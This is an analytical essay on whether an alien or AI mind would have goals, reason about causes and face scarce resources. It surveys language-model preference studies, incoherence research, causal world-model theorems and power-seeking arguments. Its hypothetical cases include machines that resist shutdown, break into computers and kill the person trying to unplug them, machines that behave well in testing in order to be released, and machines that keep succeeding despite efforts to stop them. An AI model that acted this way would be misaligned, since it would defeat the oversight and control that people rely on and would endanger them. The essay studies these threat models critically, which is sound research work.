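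When a biologist asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that its goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is consistent, but it means that nobody could know the machine's goal until they saw whether it switched. Häggström's reasoning also depends on the machine still knowing what counts as a paperclip. It doesn't cover a machine whose goal involves phlogiston and that has since lost that concept.

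### What language models choose

Existing AI systems are poor examples of radically non-human minds because people trained them on human writing. They are still useful for testing whether anyone can detect goals in a system that was not deliberately given any.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and made each model say which it preferred, asking about each pair several times and in both orders. Then they tried to find a set of utilities that would account for the answers.

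Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a loop like the one with the fruit. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

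Critics doubt that these results show anything like wanting. A model that has no preference must still answer "A" or "B", and some models then tended to pick whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of indifference and average over the two orders. A more serious objection is that the answers may show only how a model responds to this kind of question. *Do LLMs have desires* argues that people show what they value by working for it, and choosing between two sentences takes no effort. It proposes telling a model that some outcome will happen if it does well on a task, and checking whether it works harder for the outcomes it claims to prefer.

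The models' preferences may be consistent because the models learned from text by people who mostly rank things consistently, and absorbed a rough average of those rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models were more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Preferences learned this way would be less alien, but they could still do harm if a model acted on them.

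### A hot mess

Other researchers think capable systems may be less likely to pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, behave inconsistently and change their objectives. He questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would be more coherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by dividing the errors of AI models into two parts. An archer whose arrows all land a little to the left of the target has a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. An archer whose arrows land all over the place has a high variance. The researchers defined a model's incoherence as the share of its total error that comes from variance:

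$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A model would score 0 if it gave the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its wrong answers were scattered evenly around the right one.

Hägele and colleagues put the same questions to several models from 2025, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included difficult science questions, software problems and questions about safety. In every case, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Within one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question made the errors more coherent. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

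Almost at once, a writer called RobertM complained in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is quite different from the word's ordinary meaning. The complaint seems fair, since a chess player who wants to win every game but blunders in a different way each time has very incoherent errors and a stable goal. By this definition, a model can also become more incoherent as it improves. If its squared bias falls from 10 to 1 while its variance falls from 30 to 9, it makes far fewer errors, but its incoherence rises from 75 to 90 per cent. A commenter on the post found the paper's premise hard to reconcile with an industry competing to build models that stay coherent for longer and longer.

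*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the matter even on the paper's own terms. Hard questions probably cause both longer reasoning and more scattered answers, so the longer reasoning may not cause the scatter. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although they were about as accurate. But a model might reason longer on the attempts where it is already unsure.

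Even if the main finding is right, it applies to tasks where the researchers knew the correct answer and the model had been trained toward it. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers trained a model toward a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model improved.

### Looking inside as well

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in both senses. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in a series of mazes, one move at a time. It did worse in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. When the researchers rotated a maze, reflected it or swapped the start with the goal, the model did about as well as before. This suggests that it was responding to the goal's location, not just following a habit such as moving to the right.

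The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's actions mostly fitted this map, even where the map was inaccurate. A move that looks like a failure to pursue the goal may therefore be sensible for a system that is mistaken about where the goal is, and an observer who watched only its behaviour might not be able to tell the difference.

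Arghal and colleagues told the model to reach the goal square in each maze. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key where it was, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. It nearly always reached the goal square, but knowing that this was its assigned goal wouldn't have been enough to predict the detours.

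## Whether an intelligence must reason about causes

Causal descriptions fit both an influenza virus and a doctor treating a fever, but only the doctor reasons about causes. The virus causes fevers without having any concept of a cause, while the doctor chooses a medicine because of its likely effect.

Most of the risk argument requires only that a machine can be accurately described in causal terms, but a machine that behaved well during testing in order to be released would also have to reason about causes itself.

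### The case that causation is a human idea

Immanuel Kant held that the human mind uses the concept of cause to organise experience, rather than learning the concept from it. On this view, people will find causes in whatever they experience, but they can't conclude that things in themselves have causes.

In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77, Kant described an "intuitive" intellect that would grasp each whole directly, and the parts through the whole. People instead think with general concepts and rely on their senses to supply particular things. Someone who has the concept of a dog still has to look to know whether there is one in the garden. People can distinguish what is merely possible from what is actual because, for them, thinking of something is separate from finding it. Everything the intuitive intellect thought of would exist, so it would have no idea that anything could have been otherwise.

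An intellect like this would have little use for ordinary causal reasoning. Someone who asks whether a cigarette caused a fire usually wants to know what would have happened if nobody had dropped the cigarette, which is a question about something merely possible.

But Kant claimed only that the idea of such an intellect contains no contradiction, and said he didn't need to prove that one is possible. Such an intellect is also a poor model of an AI system, which gets its information from outside and can easily represent things that don't exist.

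Kant's claims about the human point of view in these passages mainly concern explanation by purposes. He thought no human could explain even a blade of grass without supposing that something had intended it, and that it was absurd to hope that another Newton would someday manage it. Less than seventy years later, Charles Darwin explained how plants could become well suited to their surroundings without anyone intending it. Kant seems to have mistaken a gap in the science of his time for a permanent limit of the human mind.

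Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, thought that advanced physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none. He wrote that the law of causality survived, "like the monarchy, only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm".

One of his examples is a machine that gives out a ticket when someone puts in a penny. There must be some delay between the penny and the ticket, and an earthquake might upset the machine in the meantime. For the cause to guarantee the ticket, it would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. It would then include so much of the surroundings that it would almost certainly never happen twice.

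Physicists avoid this problem by using equations. From the positions and velocities of the planets today, they can calculate where the planets will be in a century or where they were a century ago. The calculation works in both directions and doesn't identify either state as the cause of the other.

If Russell was right, an alien could master astronomy without the concept of a cause. But astronomers can predict how planets move without having to act on them, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that people need to know about causes in order to choose what to do. Her example was a letter in which an insurance company pointed out that its customers lived longer than other companies' customers. The company insured university staff, who tended to live longer anyway, so the difference was no reason to expect that buying a policy would lengthen her life. In *Two Bits of Noûs From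 1979*, Ismael and Price compare her argument to a familiar one in decision theory, that people who choose actions based on what usually accompanies those actions will sometimes choose badly.

Russell accepted that some events in everyday life dependably follow others, and he was willing to call the earlier event a cause in a loose sense. But in that sense he also had to call night the cause of day, and someone deciding what to do needs a stricter notion of cause.

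### The point of view of an agent

In *Causal Perspectivalism*, the philosopher Huw Price (2005) argued that "cause" depends on a point of view, as "left" does, although less obviously. Two people facing each other call different sides of the table "left", and both are right. Creatures in different circumstances could similarly have the same concept of cause and apply it to different things.

In *The practical arrow*, Price gives the example of a correlation between growing up in Berlin and craving doughnuts as an adult. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the craving still tends to follow. If an experimenter finds a way to give an adult the craving, it is no longer evidence that the person grew up in Berlin. The childhood therefore causes the craving, not the other way round. Price thinks this difference depends partly on the fact that people deliberate before they act. Agents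 who intervened in a virtual world whose processes ran in the opposite direction to their own would find that causes and effects there didn't line up with those processes in the usual way.

Critics object that on this kind of account there would be no causes without people. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, discusses the example of the Earth's motion around the sun, which causes the seasons although nobody can control it. He and Peter Menzies had earlier compared causation to colour, which many philosophers explain by how things look to people. He now prefers to say he is explaining why creatures like us talk about causes, not what causes are. DeWitt defends a compromise in which human concerns help pick out causes but the relation between a cause and its effect is objective.

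This dispute does little to support the inconceivability argument, because anyone who deliberates and acts has this point of view, human or not. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel describe a model of a non-human agent that obeys the known laws of physics. They claim the agent has the mixture of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability that Price thinks a creature needs to use causal concepts.

A mind that never acted would be more likely to lack causal concepts. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that could watch the world and talk to one another but couldn't intervene in anything. He thought they might have some concept of cause, connected with explaining events, but not ours, which he thought people can acquire only by starting from their own actions. He also imagined the trees watching a world that ran backwards. A sapling would shrink to a pip, an apple would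 form around it, and the apple would roll along the ground and leap up onto a branch. The trees could find nothing earlier to explain why the apple started to roll, so they would explain it by what happened afterwards.

Price adds a stranger case, based on the angels in the film *Wings of Desire*. Each angel sits on someone's shoulder and predicts what that person will do, but has no preferences and makes no decisions. He then imagines a mind related to its own body in the same way. It might know a great deal about what its body would do, but it would have no idea of being in control.

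### Beings who think in least times

In Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998), physicists make little progress in talking to aliens called heptapods until they bring up Fermat's principle, that light travelling between two points follows the route that takes the least time. People usually describe a ray of light entering water moment by moment, saying that it reaches the surface, slows down and bends. The heptapods find it more natural to start with the whole journey.

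The two descriptions make the same predictions. Suppose that light travels from a lamp above a pond to a coin at the bottom. It moves about three quarters as fast in water as in air, so the straight line isn't the quickest route. Light saves time by travelling a little further through the air and a little less far through the water. If the lamp is at height *a*, the coin is at depth *b*, they are a horizontal distance *d* apart, and the ray enters the water at a distance *x* from the point below the lamp, the journey takes

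$$T(x)=\frac{\sqrt{a^2+x^2}}{v_{\text{air}}}+\frac{\sqrt{b^2+(d-x)^2}}{v_{\text{water}}}$$

At the quickest crossing point, a tiny shift to either side makes almost no difference to the time. Setting the derivative of *T* to zero gives

$$\frac{\sin\theta_{\text{air}}}{v_{\text{air}}}=\frac{\sin\theta_{\text{water}}}{v_{\text{water}}}$$

where the angles are those between the ray and the vertical. This is Snell's law, the ordinary rule for how light bends at a surface. With either description, a ray that arrives at 45 degrees continues at about 32 degrees. (Strictly, light can also follow some routes that aren't the quickest, as long as tiny changes to them make almost no difference to the time.)

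If someone slid a sheet of glass into the beam, a human physicist would work out how much the light bent at each surface, while a heptapod would look for the light's new quickest route. Both would correctly predict where the light would land. The heptapod can therefore work out what would happen if someone moved the glass, even if it never thinks of the glass as making the light bend.

Chiang's heptapods are more alien in another way, because they know their own future and say what they already know they will say. Such beings would have nothing to decide, so they might lack the agent's point of view that Price describes, which requires some ignorance of the future. But there is no known way for a mind to acquire such complete knowledge of its future. Even in the story, a human can truthfully say that the heptapods' arrival caused the narrator, a linguist, to learn a new language.

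### Seeing a low reading and setting one

A barometer usually falls before a storm, so a low reading is a good reason to bring in the washing. But nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down.

Suppose that a perfectly accurate barometer reads low on 20 days out of 100, and that there are storms on 14 of those days. There are storms on only 4 of the other 80. The probability of a storm on a day when someone *sees* a low reading is

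$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low})=\frac{14}{20}=0.70$$

If someone *sets* the barometer to low every morning, the weather takes no notice, and there are still 18 storms in 100 days. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting something from outside:

$$P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=\frac{14+4}{100}=0.18$$

A causal model is a representation from which we can work out both numbers. It includes a diagram of which things directly affect which, and the probabilities for each link. In this example, air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. To work out what happens when someone pushes the needle, we remove the link from the pressure to the barometer and leave everything else as it was.

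On the interventionist definition, one thing causes another if there is some way of setting the first that would change the probability of the second. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, illustrates this with smoking. People with smoker's breath are more likely to get cancer, but a smoker who wants to avoid cancer should give up cigarettes rather than freshen their breath.

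Records alone may not show which model is right. A perfect barometer and the air pressure always change together, so 100 days of records would look the same if the barometer controlled the pressure.

The definition doesn't mention people, so a falling branch that moves a barometer's needle can count as an intervention just as a finger can. The definition also helps explain why Russell found no causes in the equations of astronomy. Pearl points out that a model of the whole universe leaves nothing outside it to intervene, so there are no interventions and therefore no causes in it. But a machine, however intelligent, will be only part of the universe and will intervene on things outside itself.

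By this definition, causal descriptions fit any machine that people could build. If technicians cut the power to its computers, it will stop, and if it releases a dangerous virus, people will fall ill. Both claims are true whatever concepts the machine uses.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

It is harder to show that the machine must itself represent causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

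They measure how well an agent copes by its regret, which is the difference between the average score it gets and the best average score anyone could get. An agent's policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. Its regret is never more than *δ* if, for every change *σ* in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

Here *U* is the score, *π<sub>σ</sub>* is the agent's policy after the change, and *π\*<sub>σ</sub>* is the best possible policy. If this holds, someone who knew the agent's policies could infer a causal model of everything in the environment that affects its score. The model would be exact if the agent always made the best decision. If the agent had a little regret, the errors in the model's probabilities would grow roughly in proportion to *δ*, and weak causal links might be missing.

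The theorem has several conditions.

- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. A weather forecast meets this condition, but steering a car doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this condition.
- No single decision can be best in every situation, or the agent would have nothing to learn.
- The agent must cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, including parts it can't observe, and with random mixtures of those changes.
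- The person working out the model must know how the agent's decisions are scored and what the relevant parts of the environment are.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which change has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to find out what changed for itself would need to know at least as much. Even when all the conditions hold, the result has a few exceptions, in which the probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

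The proof works mainly by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, a machine might decide each morning whether fishing boats should stay in harbour. It scores one point if it keeps them in on a stormy day or sends them out on a calm one, and nothing otherwise. It should therefore keep them in whenever a storm is more likely than not. A tester tells it that somebody has pushed the barometer to low and that a storm-making device may be switched on. With probability *q* the device stays off and the weather takes its natural course, and otherwise there will certainly be a storm.

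With the device off, the chance of a storm is still 0.18, so the overall chance is (1 − *q*) + 0.18*q*. This equals one half when *q* is about 0.61. If the machine always makes the best decision, it will keep the boats in below that value and send them out above it. A tester who didn't know the natural chance of a storm could calculate it from the value of *q* at which the machine switched. The tester could then repeat the test with other settings, using a device that guarantees calm weather when a storm is already likely.

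| What the tester sets | What the device produces | Value of *q* at which the machine switches | Natural chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer low | Storm | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Barometer high | Storm | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Pressure low | Calm | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pressure normal | Storm | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The tester has learned, just by watching the machine's decisions, that the chance of a storm depends on the pressure but not on the barometer. A machine that didn't distinguish between a needle that fell on its own and one that somebody pushed down would keep the boats in on days when the needle was pushed. With the device off, it would be right on only 18 per cent of those days, when it could have been right on 82 per cent, so its regret would be 0.64.

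If the machine has a little regret, the tester can infer its model only roughly. With regret of at most 0.1, the machine could switch anywhere between about 0.55 and 0.67 in the first test, so the tester could conclude only that the chance of a storm was between about 9 and 25 per cent.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and compared the agents' regret with the errors in the recovered models. They also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes, whichever outcomes the agent is scored on. For example, a machine that had learned how storms work in order to protect fishing boats could use the same knowledge to sink them.

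The theorem is about the information in a machine's policies, not how the machine thinks. A table that listed the right decision for every possible change would satisfy it, although nobody would say the table reasoned. But such a table would soon become too large to build, so a machine would probably need a more compact way to represent what depends on what.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

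*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. It is partly a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

Their agents can see everything in a small artificial world and can always get back to any situation they have left. Each agent receives goals made up of a series of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines the probability *P* that any given action will have any given result, with an error of no more than

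$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 20 per cent of the time, and that the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible. If the agent can manage goals with 11 steps, its policy determines the 20 per cent figure to within 19 percentage points. If it can manage 101 steps, its policy determines the figure to within 6 points.

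The proof uses goals that work like bets. A tester asks a robot to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The tester repeats the request with different values of *r*. If the robot always makes the best choice, it will choose "more than *r*" until *r* reaches 20 and then switch, so the tester can infer that the lever works about 20% of the time.

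An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model like this. To open a door at once, it only has to know which lever is most likely to work, not how likely that lever is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent always chooses the best lever.

In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 possible actions, researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The model became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

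Learning to pursue new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose flipping a switch always turns on a lamp and warms the room. A robot can use the switch to get light or warmth without knowing whether the heat comes from the lamp or from a hidden heater on the same switch. It needs to know the source of the heat only if the environment changes, for example if somebody replaces the bulb with one that gives off very little heat.

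Both theorems improve on an older one. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But according to Richens and colleagues, a regulator could satisfy that theorem by doing the same thing in every situation, which would be little evidence that it has a model.

Later researchers have relaxed some of the conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to certain tasks in which an agent makes a series of decisions that affect its environment. The paper itself considers agents that are not told which environment they are in, so anything they know about it must come from their memory of past experience. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that can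 see only part of their surroundings.

### How much this tells us about an alien mind

The theorems assume a task and a measure of success, but not that a machine has human concepts or was built or trained in any particular way. They don't cover a mind that isn't good at anything we could identify, or one that has only ever succeeded in a single unchanging environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses a thermostat as an example of the second case.

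The machine doesn't have to care about the measure of success. If it makes consistently good decisions about the boats under every change, those decisions contain a causal model of the weather, even if the machine has no interest in boats or no goals at all.

But a tester who chooses the wrong measure can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the machine's designers made it treat losing a boat in a storm as ten times as bad as missing a day's fishing. It would keep the boats in whenever the chance of a storm was above one in eleven. When somebody pushed the barometer to low, it would keep them in even with the storm-making device off. A tester who thought both mistakes were equally bad would conclude that the machine believed a storm was more likely than not.

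Dummett's trees are not a clear exception. They can't act, but they can make forecasts, and the 2024 theorem covers forecasts that don't affect the weather. If a gardener kept interfering with things around the trees, and the trees still forecast accurately whenever they knew what the gardener had done, their forecasts would contain a causal model, even if the trees had never caused anything on purpose. The same is true of a heptapod that can predict light's path wherever someone puts the glass.

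The kind of machine that worries people most is one that would keep succeeding whatever they did to stop it. Cutting off its power, changing its passwords or giving it false information would change its environment, and to succeed despite all such changes, it would have to distinguish what caused its success from what merely accompanied it. The theorems don't strictly apply to a machine that copes with only some changes, but Richens and Everitt expect its policies would still reveal part of a causal model. However, a machine doesn't need a causal model to be dangerous, just as a forest fire doesn't need one to destroy a town.

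The theorems also do not guarantee that people could understand the model. Richens and Everitt suggest that it will always be possible to extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and adaptable system. This may be true in principle, but their general method involves studying each part of the environment while fixing all the others in every combination. If an environment has 30 parts with two possible states each, studying just one part means fixing the other 29 in more than 500 million combinations.

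Testers can also manipulate only the things they have thought of. Someone who had never heard of air pressure could move a barometer's needle and find that this didn't change the weather. They might still notice that the machine stopped relying on the barometer once somebody moved the needle, and correctly suspect that something they had no word for was affecting both the needle and the storms.

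## Whether every intelligence faces scarce resources

A thing is scarce when there is less of it than somebody wants, so scarcity depends on both how much there is and how much anyone wants. Air, for example, is scarce in a sunken submarine but not on a hillside. A mind that wanted nothing would find nothing scarce, even if it had only one battery left to run on.

The paperclip machine is dangerous because the matter within its reach is limited and because it always has a use for more. The risk argument needs both conditions. Someone who doubts that "scarce resource" applies to an alien mind could mean that such a mind might escape the physical limits, or that it might not want anything they limit.

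### Minsky's aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that people would probably be able to talk to intelligent aliens if the aliens were willing. He reasoned that all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials, and that these limits push them toward similar ideas. The idea of an object helps a mind keep track of space and materials, and the idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time. He also expected any intelligence to have ways of allocating scarce resources.

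Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, and above all to solve them quickly. He estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to produce flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. A being with unlimited time and memory could try every possibility in turn, so it would have little need for intelligence in this sense.

Minsky imagined a critic asking why aliens couldn't take in whole scenes at once, rather as Kant's intuitive intellect grasps wholes before parts, instead of dividing them into objects. He replied that this would take too many resources. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations. A mind that treated each combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience.

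Minsky also had some experimental evidence, from examining the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs with his student Daniel Bobrow. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any mind searching through simple ideas would find arithmetic long before it found a rival to it. He suspected the same was true of ideas about causes, goals and economics, but he worked out only the case of arithmetic, and economics seems much more likely to have rivals.

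Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and accepted that they might hold only for fairly early stages of a mind's evolution. But his doubts are mostly about which ideas aliens would use. His starting point, that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, is much safer, because an organism can be short of a resource without having any concept of it, as a young beech in a dense wood is short of light.

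### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit, the smallest unit of information. The amount depends on the temperature *T* of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero, and on a constant of nature, *k*. In a warm room, at 300 kelvin, it is

$$E_{\min}=kT\ln 2\approx 1.38\times10^{-23}\times 300\times 0.693\approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

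This is a tiny amount, but some calculations are enormous. Chess has roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. A machine that examined every game and erased one bit after each would need about 3 × 10<sup>99</sup> joules. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield only about 10<sup>70</sup> joules.

A cleverer machine would examine positions instead of games, since many games pass through the same position. There are roughly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and erasing one bit for each would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules. Humanity would take more than two thousand years to use that much energy at its present rate, but the Sun emits it in about four thousandths of a second. Intelligence can therefore make a resource go much further, but the cleverer machine still needs energy.

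Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature. A computer can also avoid erasing anything by keeping all its intermediate results, but then it needs more memory, or extra time to undo its steps.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and nearly 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A mind as wide as that orbit could contain vast amounts of machinery, but one side could not respond to an event on the other until nearly 17 minutes had passed.

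A machine could escape these limits only if much of physics were false. It would have to turn the heat around it back into useful work with no other effect, send signals faster than light, and store unlimited information in a limited space. Even then, it couldn't use the same iron for a bridge and an anchor at the same time. Scarcity would disappear completely only if using something for one purpose never left less of it for any other.

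Human physics may be wrong in places. A machine that understood it better might find a source of energy as unexpected as pitchblende. That would move the limits, possibly a long way, but it wouldn't be a reason to think there were none.

### The argument for instrumental convergence

A physical limit on a resource matters only to something that needs that resource. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses it as an example of a creature that no longer needs intelligence. Its brain tissue is still finite, but that limit matters less because the sea squirt now needs less of the tissue.

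The case for thinking that advanced AI would nearly always want more resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes several "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. The argument, with a few missing steps filled in, is as follows.

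1. The machine has a goal, and does whatever it expects to achieve that goal best.
2. For most goals, more resources would make success greater or more likely.
3. Getting more resources usually costs less than it gains, judged by the goal itself.
4. A sufficiently intelligent machine will notice this.
5. So machines with most goals will try to get more resources.

A machine's pursuit of resources endangers people only if they need the same resources and the machine has no strong reason to leave them enough. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computers and money for chess tutors would help it win, so it breaks into other people's computers and robs banks. It also kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts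 against murder.

The word "drive" makes this sound like hunger, and Bostrom prefers to avoid it. He points out that filling in a tax return helps people with very different aims stay out of trouble, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. The argument applies even to a machine that doesn't feel greedy, but it depends on the third premise, which supporters often leave unstated and which is the one critics attack most often.

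### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to state the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example shows the main idea. An agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, and it cares only about the reward it gets there.

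Suppose somebody draws each of the four rewards independently from the same probability distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four lie to the right, so the right path is best three times in four.

The theorem itself doesn't depend on random rewards. Whenever the rewards make the left path best, as with 9 for A and 5, 3 and 1 for B, C and D, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right path best. So every arrangement that favours the left has a partner that favours the right, but some that favour the right, such as those in which C is best, have no partner on the left. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 6 favour the left path and 18 the right.

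Turner and colleagues treat being switched off as an end state like A, because a machine that is off can't go on to anything else. If the machine had a thousand other possible end states, being switched off would be best for only one arrangement in 1,001. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. For most possible rewards, including ones unrelated to the usual score, the best strategy avoids being immediately eaten by a ghost.

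They define the *power* an agent has in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average over many possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of the best of *n* end states is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The left path is therefore worth 0.5 on average and the right path 0.75. Each further option adds less, so ten would be worth 0.91 and a thousand 0.999.

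The proof covers only agents that always make the best choice, in simplified worlds with finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the first condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that many imperfect ways of choosing have the same tendency, provided that changing the agent's target can redirect it from one outcome to another.

A bigger difficulty is that engineers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose engineers train a machine to take the left path and accept being switched off. If the training works nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves the machine with random rewards that send it left a quarter of the time, it will go left 92.5 per cent of the time overall. The theorem then applies only to the failures, and even those may not be random. A machine that has learned slightly the wrong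 goal, like a turtle hatchling that heads for light instead of the sea, will probably pursue something close to what its engineers intended.

The result also depends on how we count the end states. Being switched off is one state in the example, but "off in the cupboard" and "off on the workbench" could be two. If a machine cared about such differences, there might be more end states on the left than on the right. The inconceivability argument bears most directly on the theorem here, because an alien mind might divide up outcomes in a way that no human would think of. But however we count the end states, a path that leaves open everything another path does and more, and has no added disadvantage, is at least as good for any goal.

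### Having power and pursuing it

Extra options usually do cost something. In the fork example, suppose that taking the right path costs an amount *c*, measured on the same scale as the rewards. The probability that it is still the best path is

$$\frac34-c+\frac{c^4}{4}$$

The right path is best only about half the time if the cost is a quarter of the highest possible reward, and 27 per cent of the time if the cost is half that reward.

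The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks supporters of the argument overlook this. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some supporters reply that everything a superintelligence did would have smaller drawbacks. But a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which, according to the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer from its intelligence.

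Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires and calculates what she would be likely to choose. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, she leans slightly toward actions with more certain results, and tends to favour keeping her present desires and keeping more choices open. Gallow doesn't find a general tendency to seek survival, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false".

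The result about pairs of actions still allows some first steps to be more likely than others. Suppose Sia has four plans, three of which begin with earning money. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a three in four chance that the best of the four begins with earning money. The fork example works the same way, as does one of Gallow's own, in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, with the same choice each day. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that she will let the first one go.

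An agent that keeps its choices open may still risk its life, though. Gallow also imagines that Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, and that she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so with random desires she will probably play. Whether more resources would open up more worthwhile plans than they closed off depends on her situation, and nobody can settle that by studying rational choice alone.

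In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partially defends convergence. He assumes that an agent will choose the option with the best expected result, and asks what an observer who knew nothing about its final goals could predict. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that observers often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, if a machine could take control of either a forest or a copper mine, which one would make it more powerful depends on whether it has more use for wood or for copper.

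An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. A machine that could control the forest, the mine and everything else would hardly need to choose between wood and copper. Tarsney's conclusion is therefore more worrying than it sounds, because the theory predicts best when the stakes are highest. But no one has seen an agent in that position, and most agents will face smaller choices.

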